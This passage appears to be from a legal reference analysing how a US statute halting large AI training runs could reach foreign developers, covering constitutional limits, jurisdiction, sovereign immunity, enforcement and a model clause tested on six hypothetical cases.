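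Each order should include a written finding that identifies the run and the link. In case 3, for instance, it would name the cloud company, the site and the contract. A court could check those facts quickly, and the official would have to notice if the link was missing. If there is no time to write the finding beforehand, the statute could allow 72 hours after the order. Secret evidence need not prevent this, because IEEPA already lets the government show classified material to a reviewing judge in private. (What notice the Constitution requires is a matter of due process, which the next section covers.)

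Finally, Congress should specify which court hears challenges to a halt order. In the tariff litigation, two small businesses won in a federal trial court in Washington, but the Supreme Court ordered their case dismissed because it belonged in the Court of International Trade. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the tariffs stayed in force throughout the appeals. The Supreme Court ruled about a year after the first tariffs.

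Congress did better with its 2024 law on TikTok, which sent every challenge straight to the D.C. Circuit and set deadlines for filing. That court ruled within seven months of TikTok's petition, and the Supreme Court ruled within another six weeks. A halt statute could use the same court but require a petition within 30 days and a ruling within 60. The order would stay in force in the meantime unless the court found it probably unlawful.

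An engineer should still be able to argue at a later criminal trial that the order never covered her work, even after the deadline for challenging it, since she may not have known about the order in time to sue. For companies that received the order, Congress could make the early challenge their only chance to contest it, but the statute would have to say so expressly. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that without such language, a trial court may decide for itself whether an agency has read its statute correctly, even after the time for a direct challenge has passed.

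## What clear wording cannot fix: constitutional limits and defendants out of reach

Once a halt statute clearly covers a foreign run, the developer's remaining arguments are mostly constitutional. It can argue that Congress had no power to pass the statute, or that suing or prosecuting it in the United States would be unfair. It can also ignore a halt order if it has no staff or property that US officials can reach.

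### Which power supports the statute

Every federal statute must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress. The obvious source for a halt is the Foreign Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce "with foreign Nations". The Supreme Court has said little about how far this power extends over conduct abroad. Lower courts have addressed the question mainly in prosecutions of Americans who abused children in other countries.

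Prosecutors charged Joseph Park, an English teacher, with abusing a boy and producing child pornography in Vietnam in 2015. A trial judge dismissed the indictment, ruling that Congress lacked the power to criminalize the conduct, but the D.C. Circuit reinstated it in *United States v. Park* (2019). The appeals court relied mainly on a treaty against the sexual exploitation of children, which 176 countries had joined and which lets each country punish its own nationals wherever they offend. The court also found support in the commerce power. Child sexual exploitation is a multibillion-dollar trade, and the court thought that leaving some conduct abroad unpunished could weaken the whole effort against it.

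The Third Circuit's *U.S. v. Clay* (2025) treated the commerce power as sufficient by itself. Corrigan Clay had abused his adopted daughter in Haiti, and no money was involved. The court noted that Congress may regulate commerce "with" foreign nations but "among" the states, and it considered the foreign power broader, partly because regulating abroad does not intrude on state governments. It concluded that Congress could ban all such abuse by Americans, because a law requiring proof of payment would miss much of the paid abuse. The Tenth Circuit had reasoned similarly in *United States v. Durham* (2018), a case about abuse in Kenya.

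The Sixth Circuit (2022) disagreed in the case of Micky Rife, who abused two girls in Cambodia years after moving there. Judge Raymond Kethledge held that the commerce power did not cover Rife's crimes and upheld the conviction only because of the treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Foreign Commerce Clause Power Questioned* (2022) notes that his opinion conflicts with other appeals courts' decisions and that he invited the Supreme Court to revisit its own. Justice Thomas also favours a narrower power. In 2017, in an opinion no other justice joined, he argued that the Court should hear a sex trafficker's challenge to an order to compensate a victim for exploitation in Australia. The Heritage Foundation's *Justice Clarence Thomas Questions Congress’ Power to Regulate Business Abroad* quotes his view that the federal government is "not the world's lawgiver".

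A halt statute should be easier to defend than these convictions, because training a large model is plainly an economic activity. In case 3, an American company sells computing capacity to a foreign customer, which is commerce with a foreign nation even on Kethledge's reading. In cases 1 and 2, American money and services cross the border, and in case 4 the split run sends data across it.

Case 5 is the hardest to justify under the commerce power because the foreign developer trades with nobody in the United States. The government would have to argue that a dangerous model would substantially affect American commerce. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a comparable argument in *United States v. Davila-Mendoza* (2020), which concerned a foreign crew caught with drugs in Jamaican waters. A government laboratory that sells nothing, as in case 6, raises the same difficulty. Congress can help by making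 findings about the economic damage such a model could do. The D.C. Circuit noted that findings can show a court how a law relates to commerce, although Congress need not make them or name the power it is using.

Congress may also "define and punish" offences against the law of nations. In *United States v. Bellaizac-Hurtado* (2012), Panamanian forces caught four men with cocaine in Panama's waters, and Panama agreed to let the United States prosecute them. The government relied on this power alone to defend the drug statute. The Eleventh Circuit threw out the convictions, holding that Congress may define an offence under this power only if customary international law already recognises it. The court found that states do not treat drug trafficking as a crime under international law, even though nearly every country bans it. AI training is much further from qualifying, so this power would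 not currently support a halt in any of the six cases.

A treaty would provide the firmest constitutional support. Under *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Congress may pass a law to carry out a valid treaty even if it would otherwise lack the power to do so. In Clay's case, the court added that the law may go beyond the treaty's minimum requirements, but that Congress cannot rely on a treaty only loosely related to the subject. No treaty yet requires countries to stop large training runs. If the United States and the host countries agreed on one, Congress could use it to support prosecutions wherever the host country had joined. The United States would most need that support against developers in countries that had refused to join, but the treaty would help least there.

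### Whether an American trial would be fair

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take anyone's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Some appeals courts treat this as a limit on prosecuting foreigners for what they do abroad. In *United States v. Davis* (1990), the Coast Guard found marijuana on a sailing boat off California. The Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors must show a sufficient connection (a "nexus") between the defendant and the United States, so that the prosecution is not arbitrary or fundamentally unfair. Evidence that the captain was smuggling the drugs to California satisfied the test.

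The Second Circuit adopted the same test in *United States v. Yousef* (2003). Ramzi Yousef had plotted in the Philippines to blow up a dozen American airliners, so the connection was easy to find. The connection was less obvious in *United States v. Al Kassar* (2011) because the defendants had acted entirely abroad. They were international arms dealers who agreed to sell weapons to US informants posing as Colombian guerrillas. The informants said they would use the weapons against Americans in Colombia. The court held that a foreigner who aims to harm the United States, its citizens or its interests has a sufficient nexus.

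Other circuits have required less, mostly in cases about drug ships. The Third Circuit held in *United States v. Martinez-Hidalgo* (1993) that no nexus was needed, because countries everywhere condemn drug trafficking and a trafficker has little reason to be surprised by a trial. The First Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Cardales* (1999), where the ship's home country had consented.

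American engineers would gain little from any of these tests, since the United States may regulate its citizens wherever they live. A foreign engineer in case 3 would probably have a sufficient nexus, because she trains on machines that she knows an American company controls. The chief scientist in case 5 has a much better defence. She wants to build a better model and does not aim to harm Americans, so *Al Kassar* does not clearly cover her. The drug cases don't help the government, because few countries condemn large training runs and her own government has not consented. Prosecutors could argue that she knowingly endangered Americans by continuing after an official warning. *Al Kassar* does not make an aim to harm the only possible nexus, but a court would have to extend the case law to convict her.

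Due process also requires fair notice that conduct may be criminal. In *Al Kassar* the Second Circuit held that defendants need not foresee an American prosecution if they would reasonably understand that their conduct is criminal and could lead to prosecution somewhere. People who sell missiles to guerrillas understand that, but an engineer in Abu Dhabi whose data centre has every local permit may not realise that the work could be prosecuted anywhere.

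A halt statute can supply the notice by making it a crime for a foreigner to continue a run only after she learns of an order that identifies it. The government could publish the order and send it to her employer and the host government. This would answer a complaint about surprise, but it would not create a nexus, because otherwise any country could gain authority over a foreigner just by notifying her.

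A 2020 U.S. Supreme Court decision, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, casts some doubt on whether foreigners abroad can make these arguments. Congress had said that groups receiving US funding to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, and American charities objected on behalf of their foreign affiliates. The Court ruled against the charities five to three. Justice Kavanaugh called it "long settled" that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution, a principle the charities had not disputed. Just Security's *Immigration Maximalism at the Supreme Court* notes that the Court had carefully avoided this question in an earlier case about a Mexican teenager whom a US border agent shot across the border.

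A strict reading of the 2020 decision could undermine the nexus test, because the chief scientist had no constitutional rights when she trained the model. But according to Courthouse News, Kavanaugh accepted that foreigners inside the United States may have due process rights in a criminal trial. She could argue that she has rights in New York, where the government would be taking her liberty, even if she had none in Abu Dhabi. The Supreme Court has not ruled on this argument, but it seems the better way to reconcile the cases, so a halt statute should not depend on her having no rights.

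*Accuracy and Adjudication*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, gives a practical reason to keep due process limits on these prosecutions. Prosecutors can use treaties to get evidence from other countries, but defendants cannot, and a US court's subpoenas almost never work abroad. A defendant might need operating logs and testimony from the Gulf to prove that her run stayed below the threshold. Congress could require prosecutors to request this evidence for her when a treaty allows it.

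### Bringing a foreign developer into a civil court

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, or authority over the particular party. In a criminal case, the defendant's presence in the courtroom provides it, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *SDNY Grapples with Fuld* explains. But the government would often want a civil injunction against a foreign developer, and the developer could object that the court lacks personal jurisdiction.

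The leading case on this objection began with terrorist attacks in Israel. In 2015 a New York jury awarded American victims $218.5 million against the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and the Palestinian Authority, and the law tripled that sum to $655.5 million. An appeals court threw out the award the next year because the attacks were not aimed at the United States. The court applied the test for state courts, which requires "minimum contacts" between a defendant and the place where the court sits.

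Congress responded with a 2019 statute that names the two organisations. They "shall be deemed to have consented" to jurisdiction in terrorism suits if they pay people imprisoned for attacks that injured or killed Americans, or the families of attackers who died. Certain activities in the United States have the same effect. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld this clause in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025).

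Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that courts require minimum contacts partly to keep the states from intruding on one another. The federal government has authority over the whole country and some authority abroad, so the Fifth Amendment allows its courts to use a more flexible test. He did not define that test, but found it enough that the statute covered one kind of suit and two named organisations, and tied jurisdiction to conduct closely related to the United States that raised important foreign policy concerns.

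The Court also left open whether jurisdiction must be reasonable in each case, since the 2019 statute would have met that requirement anyway. Justice Thomas would have held that the Fifth Amendment sets no territorial limit. The Justice Department asked the Court not to go that far yet, partly because other countries might claim the same power over Americans.

Lower courts have filled the gap in different ways. In July 2026 the Eleventh Circuit dismissed two British companies from a Helms-Burton suit over a Cuban tobacco business. *Eleventh Circuit Applies Fuld in Helms-Burton Case* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026) reports that the court no longer required minimum contacts but did require reasonableness, and thought the burden on the companies too severe. The post supports the result but criticizes the reasonableness test as too unpredictable. It argues for keeping minimum contacts unless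 Congress has specifically addressed personal jurisdiction.

A federal judge in New York instead looked for a "meaningful nexus" and used the criminal cases to define it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Personal Jurisdiction in Federal Antitrust Litigation Post-Fuld* reports that a Pennsylvania court still looked to minimum contacts. Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit on Personal Jurisdiction in Foreign-Cubed Cases* notes that courts can often avoid the problem by dismissing a case under the presumption against extraterritoriality. Courts could not do this under a halt statute that clearly applies abroad, so they would have to decide the constitutional question.

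An express clause gives the government the best chance. One modelled on the 2019 statute might read:

> A foreign person shall be deemed to have consented to personal jurisdiction in a civil action by the United States to enforce a halt order if, after receiving an order that names it, that person:
>
> (1) continues the run on computing capacity that a US person owns, controls or supplies;
>
> (2) continues the run with chips, code or model weights obtained from the United States; or
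>
> (3) offers the resulting model to people in the United States.

Like the statute in *Fuld*, this clause covers one kind of suit and lists the conduct that triggers it. Congress could not name every developer in advance, but the halt order would name the developer and give it a chance to stop. The clause would work well in case 3, but it would not cover the developer in case 5 unless that developer later offered its model to Americans.

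Congress could add a fourth trigger for any run that an official finds likely to cause mass death in the United States. A court might strike it down, because the harm from an unfinished model is a prediction and Roberts was wary of approving "more attenuated" claims. The government would point out that the Palestinian payments were also made abroad, but those payments concerned attacks that had already hurt Americans. The trigger is still worth including, with a provision that keeps the other three in force if it is struck down.

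### A government laboratory

Lower courts have generally held that foreign states are not "persons" whom the Fifth Amendment protects, so due process would probably not help the laboratory in case 6. Thomas's opinion in *Fuld* cites a treatise on legal interpretation for the rule that "person" traditionally excludes the sovereign. A statute that bans training by "any person" might therefore miss a foreign defence ministry unless it defines "person" to include foreign states and their agencies.

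Even if it does, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 protects foreign states from civil suits in US courts unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception covers commercial activity, and courts decide whether an act is commercial by its nature, not its purpose. The US government could argue that training a model is commercial by nature because companies do it too. For conduct entirely abroad, however, the exception also requires a direct effect in the United States, and an unfinished training run may not have had one. A laboratory that builds models for its country's army would also deny that it was acting like a company.

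Congress could add an exception for halt orders to the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, and personal jurisdiction would then be a smaller obstacle. Steptoe's *Due Process Post-Fuld and Statute of Limitations for ICSID Cases* describes how the Ninth Circuit found it reasonable to exercise jurisdiction over Antrix, an Indian state-owned company, partly because of the federal interests behind the act. But other countries could copy the exception and let their courts give orders to American government laboratories.

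Different immunity rules apply to criminal charges. In 2019 prosecutors charged Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank, with helping Iran evade US sanctions. The Supreme Court held in 2023 that the 1976 act gives no immunity from criminal prosecution, but told the lower court to consider immunity under older, judge-made law. In 2024 the Second Circuit found that this law did not protect a state-owned company from prosecution over its commercial dealings, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision.

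Halkbank never stood trial. It reached an agreement with the Justice Department in March 2026, and the department asked a judge to dismiss the case on June 10, according to Cohen and Ward (2026) in *US Department of Justice formally moves to drop Halkbank case*. They link the settlement to warmer relations between the United States and Turkey, whose president had called the case unlawful and "ugly". According to Hürriyet Daily News, the deal required a compliance report (*Halkbank says case in US to end fully after court approval*), and the judge approved the dismissal on June 17 (*US court dismisses case against Türkiye's Halkbank*).

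The settlement did not overturn the earlier rulings, so prosecutors could use them against a state-owned company that sells AI services. A laboratory inside a defence ministry would have a much stronger claim to immunity, because it is part of the government and does government work. Prosecution can also be slow. In this case, more than six years passed between the indictment and the dismissal, and the two governments ended the dispute before any jury heard it.

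### Stopping a run in another country

Because US officers cannot act abroad without the host government's consent, prosecutors would have to request a foreign engineer's extradition. Extradition usually requires a treaty and conduct that is a crime in both countries, and a large training run is lawful in most places. The federal code's list of extradition treaties includes neither the United Arab Emirates nor Saudi Arabia. Many other countries refuse to extradite their own citizens.

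Prosecutors can sometimes meet the requirement by charging a different offence. In 2018 Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. She argued that the case was really about American sanctions on Iran, which had no equivalent in Canada at the time. A Canadian judge let the extradition case continue in 2020 because prosecutors alleged that she had lied to a bank, which is fraud in Canada as well. Prosecutors might similarly seek the extradition of a developer who lied to its cloud company about a training run. But Meng fought extradition for almost three years, far longer than a training run takes, and then went home under an agreement.

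A foreign defendant can sometimes challenge the charges without leaving home. Kobre & Kim (2022) describe a Second Circuit decision about Muriel Bescond, a French banker whom the trial judge had treated as a fugitive. The appeals court held that she was not a fugitive, so she could contest her indictment from France. An engineer in the Gulf charged under a halt statute might likewise ask a US court to rule on the statute's reach without risking arrest.

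For a halt, pressure inside the United States is likely to work faster than extradition:

- **Assets.** The government can freeze a violator's American bank accounts and property. Sanctions can also stop American banks from handling its payments.
- **Licences.** Officials can refuse export licences, and Congress could bar a violator from selling AI services in the United States.
- **Chips.** American suppliers can stop shipments, repairs and software updates. Chips already in the data centre will keep running for some time.
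- **Staff.** Americans who keep working on the run risk prosecution when they return. The government can also cancel foreign employees' visas.
- **Contempt.** A judge can fine a party each day until it obeys. In 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks that refused to produce records kept in China. A halt statute should allow far larger fines.

Courts can also enforce contempt penalties against Americans who stay abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines on a citizen living in France who had ignored a summons to testify. The government could collect the fines from his property in the United States.

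The government can use all five levers in case 1, where the developer has its headquarters, money and most of its staff in the United States. In case 2 it can press the American partner, though the venture may continue without that partner. In case 3 the cloud company can cut off its customer, and in case 4 marshals can close the Texas site. The developer might then move the Texas part of the computation abroad, so the order should also cover the developer's other sites.

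None of the five works directly on the developer in case 5. The United States could sanction the developer's foreign suppliers and hope that its engineers travel to a country willing to arrest them, but neither would reliably stop a run that ends in six weeks.

In case 6 the foreign state may own property in the United States, but US law largely protects embassies, military property and central bank reserves from seizure by courts. The President can still freeze much of a state's money under the sanctions statute. The United States and its allies froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine. A government that considers its laboratory vital could accept a similar loss and finish the run.

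## A draft clause tested on six cases

Three versions of the same ban show how much the wording matters. The first does not mention foreign conduct: "No person shall conduct a training run above 10²⁵ operations while a halt order is in force." The second adds "in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce". The third is a model clause that states where and to whom the ban applies. All three use the 10²⁵ threshold that The Next Web reports for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

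### A pending bill that relies on commerce

The second version resembles the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as H.R. 9925, with sponsors from both parties, and shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

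The Secretary would have to find an imminent risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. Violators would face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators up to ten years in prison.

The bill does not state that these orders apply abroad. It covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", the kind of phrase the Court found too weak in *Aramco*. The best sign of foreign reach is in a different section, which requires large developers to register their principal place of business and each office they maintain in the United States. That wording suggests that some of them have headquarters elsewhere. In *Aramco*, the Court rejected a similar inference that Boureslan drew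 from Title VII's exemption for aliens.

If an order failed step one, the developer in case 1 would argue that the suspended development was taking place in the Gulf. The government could probably still stop engineers in San Francisco from using the model. The bill also makes it a crime to direct a violation, but a person in California who directs the Gulf run commits that crime only if the order covers the run.

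Another provision would make this gap worse. The Office of Representative Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes emergency orders as the only way any federal actor may restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could therefore argue that the President may not use sanctions or export controls against the Gulf run on those grounds, even though an emergency order cannot stop it either. The government would need another ground, such as foreign policy. One sentence applying the orders to foreign conduct would remove most of the problem.

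### The model clause

The clause below is an illustration written for this reference, and nobody has introduced it in Congress. It covers only the ban and its reach. A full act would also need the provisions discussed earlier on the power to issue halt orders, the orders' end dates, deadlines for court review and consent to jurisdiction.

> **(a) Prohibition.** No person, inside or outside the United States, may knowingly conduct, direct or fund a covered run, or supply computing capacity for it, while a halt order applies to the run and a link in subsection (b) is present.
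>
> **(b) Links.** The links are:
>
> (1) the person is a US person;
>
> (2) the person is a controlled foreign entity;
>
> (3) the run uses US-origin chips, or a cloud service that a US person supplies;
>
> (4) at least 1% of the run's operations take place in the United States, or someone there directs or operates the run;
>
> (5) the halt order names the run and finds, with reasons, that continuing it would have a substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect in the United States, meaning a substantial risk there of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.
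>
> No other connection is enough.
>
> **(c) Covered run.** A run is covered if it uses, or its developer plans for it to use, more than 10²⁵ operations. The count includes every operation used to train the same model, a copy of it or a model that the developer plans to merge with it, at every site inside or outside the United States.
>
> **(d) Definitions.** "Person" includes a company, a foreign state and a foreign state's agencies. "US person" means a US citizen or permanent resident, an entity formed under US law or with its principal place of business in the United States, or anyone in the United States. "Controlled foreign entity" means an entity formed abroad if US persons, and entities they control, together hold at least 50% of its equity, votes or board seats, or if a US person has the power in practice to decide whether it starts, continues or stops a run. "US-origin chip" means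 a chip designed in the United States, or made abroad with US technology or equipment that the Secretary of Commerce lists by rule.
>
> **(e) Remedies.** Each paragraph below applies to conduct outside the United States to the same extent as subsection (a).
>
> (1) *Criminal penalties.* A person who violates subsection (a) after learning of a halt order that identifies the run commits a crime.
>
> (2) *Civil orders.* The United States may sue for civil penalties and an injunction. If it proves that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, the court must order the person to stop.
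>
> (3) *Attempt, conspiracy and assistance.* A person who attempts or conspires to commit a violation, or knowingly assists one, is liable for it, even if the only link belongs to someone else involved.
>
> (4) *Private suits.* No private person may sue under this section, except an employee whose employer punishes her for reporting a covered run to the US government.
>
> The district courts have jurisdiction over these cases wherever the conduct takes place.
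>
> **(f) Comity.** The President may waive subsection (a) for runs in a country that bans the same runs and proves that it enforces the ban, and may withdraw the waiver at any time. No court may refuse or delay relief under this section because of international comity. A court may not imprison a person for an act that a foreign law older than the halt order compelled, but that person must still take every step the foreign law allows to stop the run.
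>
> **(g) Severability.** If a court holds that a link or remedy is invalid, or that it does not cover a person, the other links and remedies remain in force for everyone, including that person.

### Where each part comes from

The prohibition applies "whether inside or outside the United States," a phrase that follows the atomic weapons ban and gives the clear indication of foreign reach that the word "any" did not give in *Kiobel*. If a court still refused to apply the ban abroad, the government could use the list of verbs to argue, as in *WesternGeco*, that directing a training run from California or paying for it from New York is a domestic act. The word "knowingly" protects a bank or cloud company that does not know what its customer is training.

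Transnational Litigation Blog's *Extraterritoriality in Flux* reports that, since *RJR Nabisco*, lower courts have increasingly given statutes that pass step one the broadest reach their language permits.

The post's example is *Motorola v. Hytera*. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, hired Motorola engineers in Malaysia, who brought Motorola's designs with them. The federal trade-secrets statute applies abroad if "an act in furtherance of the offense" takes place in the United States. In 2024 the Seventh Circuit held that Hytera's marketing at American trade shows was such an act and allowed damages based on worldwide sales. A halt statute with the same phrase might cover a foreign run because an engineer presented an early result at a conference in Seattle. Link 4 requires more, either 1% of the computing or someone who directs or operates the run from US soil.

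**The links to people and companies.** Link 1 follows the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act's broad definition of a "domestic concern". Link 2 combines the ownership test in the 2012 Iran law with a simpler version of Title VII's control test.

**The chip and cloud link** draws on the foreign direct product rule and the CLOUD Act. The chip half is more vulnerable. The article *Out of Control* argues that recent versions of the foreign direct product rule probably violate international law, or soon will, and may exceed the export-control statute. It also notes that the US government agreed to limit one expansion, the Affiliates Rule, in exchange for economic concessions, which weakens the claim that the controls protect national security.

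Under a halt statute, a defendant would have no basis to argue that the chip link exceeds statutory authority, because Congress itself would have created the link. The defendant could still object under international law. If a president waived the link in return for a trade deal, the next defendant would certainly cite the waiver.

**The effects link.** Link 5 follows the antitrust formula but omits the word "direct". Litigation over that word can depend on details remote from the harm, such as a company's contract negotiations, which a judge with a few days to rule on a training run should not have to reconstruct. In a price-fixing suit that the disk-drive maker Seagate brought against its supplier NHK Spring, the location and structure of a global pricing agreement were decisive, according to PYMNTS. The parties had negotiated the agreement in the United States and it bound Seagate's foreign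 subsidiaries, so the court did not treat the overcharges as the product of independent foreign decisions.

The figures in link 5 come from the FRONTIER Act, which, unlike the model clause, does not require the harm to occur in the United States.

Subsection (c) defines a training run to include operations at every site because the Supreme Court tends to give undefined words their everyday meaning. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *SCOTUS News* (2026) quotes a football comparison from the majority opinion in *Al Otro Lado*, about when a running back "arrives in" the end zone. Without this definition, a developer would argue that a training run happens where the chips are.

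**The remedies.** *RJR Nabisco* requires a separate sign that a private right to sue applies abroad, and courts do analyze claims one at a time. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Recent Cases* reports that a court did so for trademark, trade-secret and interference claims in a case involving the company DMARC Advisor. A contributor to the blog compares the presumption to the rule against inferring private suits from statutes that do not mention them, since both push Congress to choose a law's scope and remedies itself. The model clause makes that choice by allowing only whistleblowers to sue.

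Congress should also mention assistance. One question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* was whether a statute against torture covers executives accused of aiding torture. Paragraph (3) settles that question for a halt and prevents Lawrence Hoskins's defence that Congress had left people like him off its list. The FRONTIER Act similarly binds anyone who knows of an order and acts in concert with the developer.

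That bill is also the source of the mandatory injunction, which the government could obtain without proving irreparable harm or the inadequacy of other remedies. A judge would therefore have less room to postpone an order while diplomats talk. Some penalties are weaker abroad, however. In its summary, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office proposes a "corporate death penalty" for companies that violate his bill. A US court could close an American company, but it could only bar an Emirati one from the American market.

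**The waiver.** The chip-export provision in Sanders's data centre bill also depends on other countries' laws. According to the post *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, those countries would need laws to protect humanity from AI risks, protect workers and protect the environment. Those conditions are far too demanding for a waiver in an emergency, because a country that reliably stops the same runs removes the danger regardless of its labour laws.

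**Severability.** In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down one exception to the ban on robocalls and kept the ban, relying partly on a severability clause. The FRONTIER Act has no such clause. The draft's subsection (g) also applies if a court narrows a link without striking it down, which is the more likely outcome for the chip link. If a judge released a foreign developer from link 3, link 1 would still bind a Californian developer.

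### The six cases under three versions

The table assumes that a halt order is in force and that the defendant knows about it. The last column gives the strongest objection to the result under the model clause.

| Case | Silent statute | Commerce words only | Model clause | Strongest remaining objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. US developer's own Gulf site | Probably not covered, because the training takes place abroad | Probably not covered, because *Aramco* rejected similar words | Covered by link 1 | Host-country law may forbid the developer to stop |
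| 2. Venture with a 49% US owner | Probably not covered, for the same reason | Probably not covered; American ownership does not make the training domestic | Covered by link 2 if the US partner controls runs in practice; link 1 covers the American staff | The foreign owners hold 51% and can outvote the US partner |
| 3. Foreign developer renting from a US cloud company | Probably not covered, because renting out chips is not conducting a run | Probably not covered, although the rental is foreign commerce | Links 1 and 3 cover the cloud company; link 3 covers the developer | A chip's origin may not create a genuine connection with its foreign user |
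| 4. Run split between Texas and sites abroad | Probably not covered, because the Texas part is below the threshold | Probably not covered, because the threshold still has no rule for foreign operations | Covered by link 4, and by link 1 if the developer is a US person | The government must prove how much computing took place abroad |
| 5. Foreign developer with no US ties | Not covered, because everything happens abroad | Not covered, because under *Abitron* an effect is not domestic conduct | Covered by link 5 if the order makes the finding | An American trial may be unfair, and the harm is only a forecast |
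| 6. Foreign government's laboratory | Not covered, and "person" may exclude a state | Not covered, for the same reasons | Covered if a link is present, but a court probably could not order the laboratory to stop | Sovereign immunity |

The commerce words change none of the results. They help most in case 3, where an American company sells a service to a foreign customer. Even there, the government would be enforcing a ban on training, and the training takes place abroad.

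U.S. Senate bill S. 2938, on evaluating advanced AI, has the same weakness. It covers a person who develops an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", including by taking steps to start a training run. It uses the definition of that phrase in the federal gun laws, which includes commerce between a place in a State and a place outside it. A nearly identical definition failed to overcome the presumption in *Aramco*.

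### Case 4 in numbers

Suppose the developer plans a run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is three times the threshold, and does 20% of the work in Texas. The Texas share is 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or 60% of the threshold, and the other 2.4 × 10²⁵ take place abroad. The run is therefore covered if the statute counts operations at all sites, but not if it counts only domestic ones.

Even under the silent statute, the government could argue that the conduct at issue is domestic. The ban applies to conducting a run above the threshold, and this developer is conducting part of such a run in Texas. The foreign operations would matter only for measuring the run's size. The developer would answer that the presumption applies to each part of a provision, so a court should count only what happened in the United States. A judge could reasonably accept either argument, but the developer's seems more likely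 to win after *Al Otro Lado*.

If only domestic operations count, the developer stays below the threshold as long as it does no more than a third of the work in Texas. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, the limit would be a tenth. A developer can calculate this share in advance and divide the work among its sites accordingly. If several countries adopted the same threshold and each counted only its own computing, the developer could split the 3 × 10²⁵ operations equally among four of them. Each would count 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations, and the run would be legal in all four.

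The timing of the count matters as much as the place. Suppose the developer uses 10,000 chips, 2,000 of them in Texas, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day, so the run takes about 87 days. Even across all sites, the completed operations do not pass 10²⁵ until the 29th day. If a statute counted only completed operations, the government could not act for the first four weeks.

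The FRONTIER Act may have this problem. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of a developer includes a company that has "initiated the training" of such a model, which suggests that unfinished runs count, but a defendant would argue that "was trained" covers only finished ones. The bill adds later fine-tuning to the original run's total, but it has no rule for adding up operations performed in different places.

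The model clause includes planned operations. It also includes models the developer plans to merge. Without this second provision, a developer could train four models with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each and combine them, for a total of 3.6 × 10²⁵, without any single run crossing the threshold.

The hardest part is proving the size of the run, because the government can inspect the 2,000 chips in Texas but not the 8,000 abroad. It could estimate the total from chip purchases, electricity use and the volume of weight updates passing through the Texas site. It could also seize the developer's training plan, which would show the intended size. Congress could let a court presume that a run is covered if the developer refuses to produce its records. That would be reasonable in a civil case, but in a criminal trial the prosecution must prove every element of the offence, including the size of the run.

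### Case 2: a 50% test against a test of actual control

The American developer owns 49% of the venture. A test that requires more than half of the equity, like the one in the 2012 Iran law, does not cover the venture, and neither does a test that requires 50% or more.

The result can change if the statute adds American shares together. Suppose a US pension fund owns another 2% of the venture. US persons then hold 51%, and the venture is a controlled foreign entity under the model clause. The Treasury already adds shares this way when it decides whether sanctioned people own a company.

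Indirect shares are a harder case. Suppose instead that one foreign partner owns the other 51%, and that American investors own 10% of that partner. If the statute multiplied the percentages, those investors would count as holding 5.1% of the venture, and the American total would be 54.1%. But people who own a few shares in a foreign conglomerate do not control its data centres. The model clause excludes their indirect holdings because it counts an intermediate company's shares only if a US person controls that company.

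The test of actual control depends on who can start or stop a run. If one foreign partner owns 51%, it can outvote the American developer, which owns 49%. The government would then need other evidence of American control, such as a veto over the training budget or training code that only the American staff can operate. If the 51% is spread among hundreds of small shareholders, the developer has a majority of the votes cast whenever turnout is below 98% of shares. At 90% turnout, its 49% is about 54% of the votes cast.

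The same 49% stake can therefore mean control in one venture and not in another, but an ownership test would treat both alike. An ownership test is faster, though, because an official can read a share register in an hour, while a dispute about actual control requires contracts, emails and testimony. One compromise is to presume control when US persons hold at least 25%, and give the venture a week to show otherwise. This would burden some honest minority investors, but they could usually rebut the presumption with the shareholders' agreement.

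Courts will not fill this gap for Congress. In its 2020 decision on American charities, the Supreme Court relied on the rule that separately incorporated companies are separate legal persons (Worthy News, *Supreme Court limits First Amendment rights of US companies’ foreign affiliates*).

An order under the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, binds a developer's affiliates, but an entity is an affiliate only if the control runs "through an intermediary". A Gulf company that the developer owns through a holding company would qualify, while one that it owns directly might not. Securities regulations avoid this problem by covering control that a person has "directly, or indirectly through one or more intermediaries", and the bill seems to have dropped the first half of that wording. It also leaves "control" undefined, so the parties would have to litigate whether 49% is enough.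 The government could fall back on the provision on acting in concert, which could cover a venture that knew of the order.

### Which results are holdings and which are predictions

No court has applied any of these versions to AI, but the Supreme Court has already settled more of the reasoning behind some of the results than behind others.

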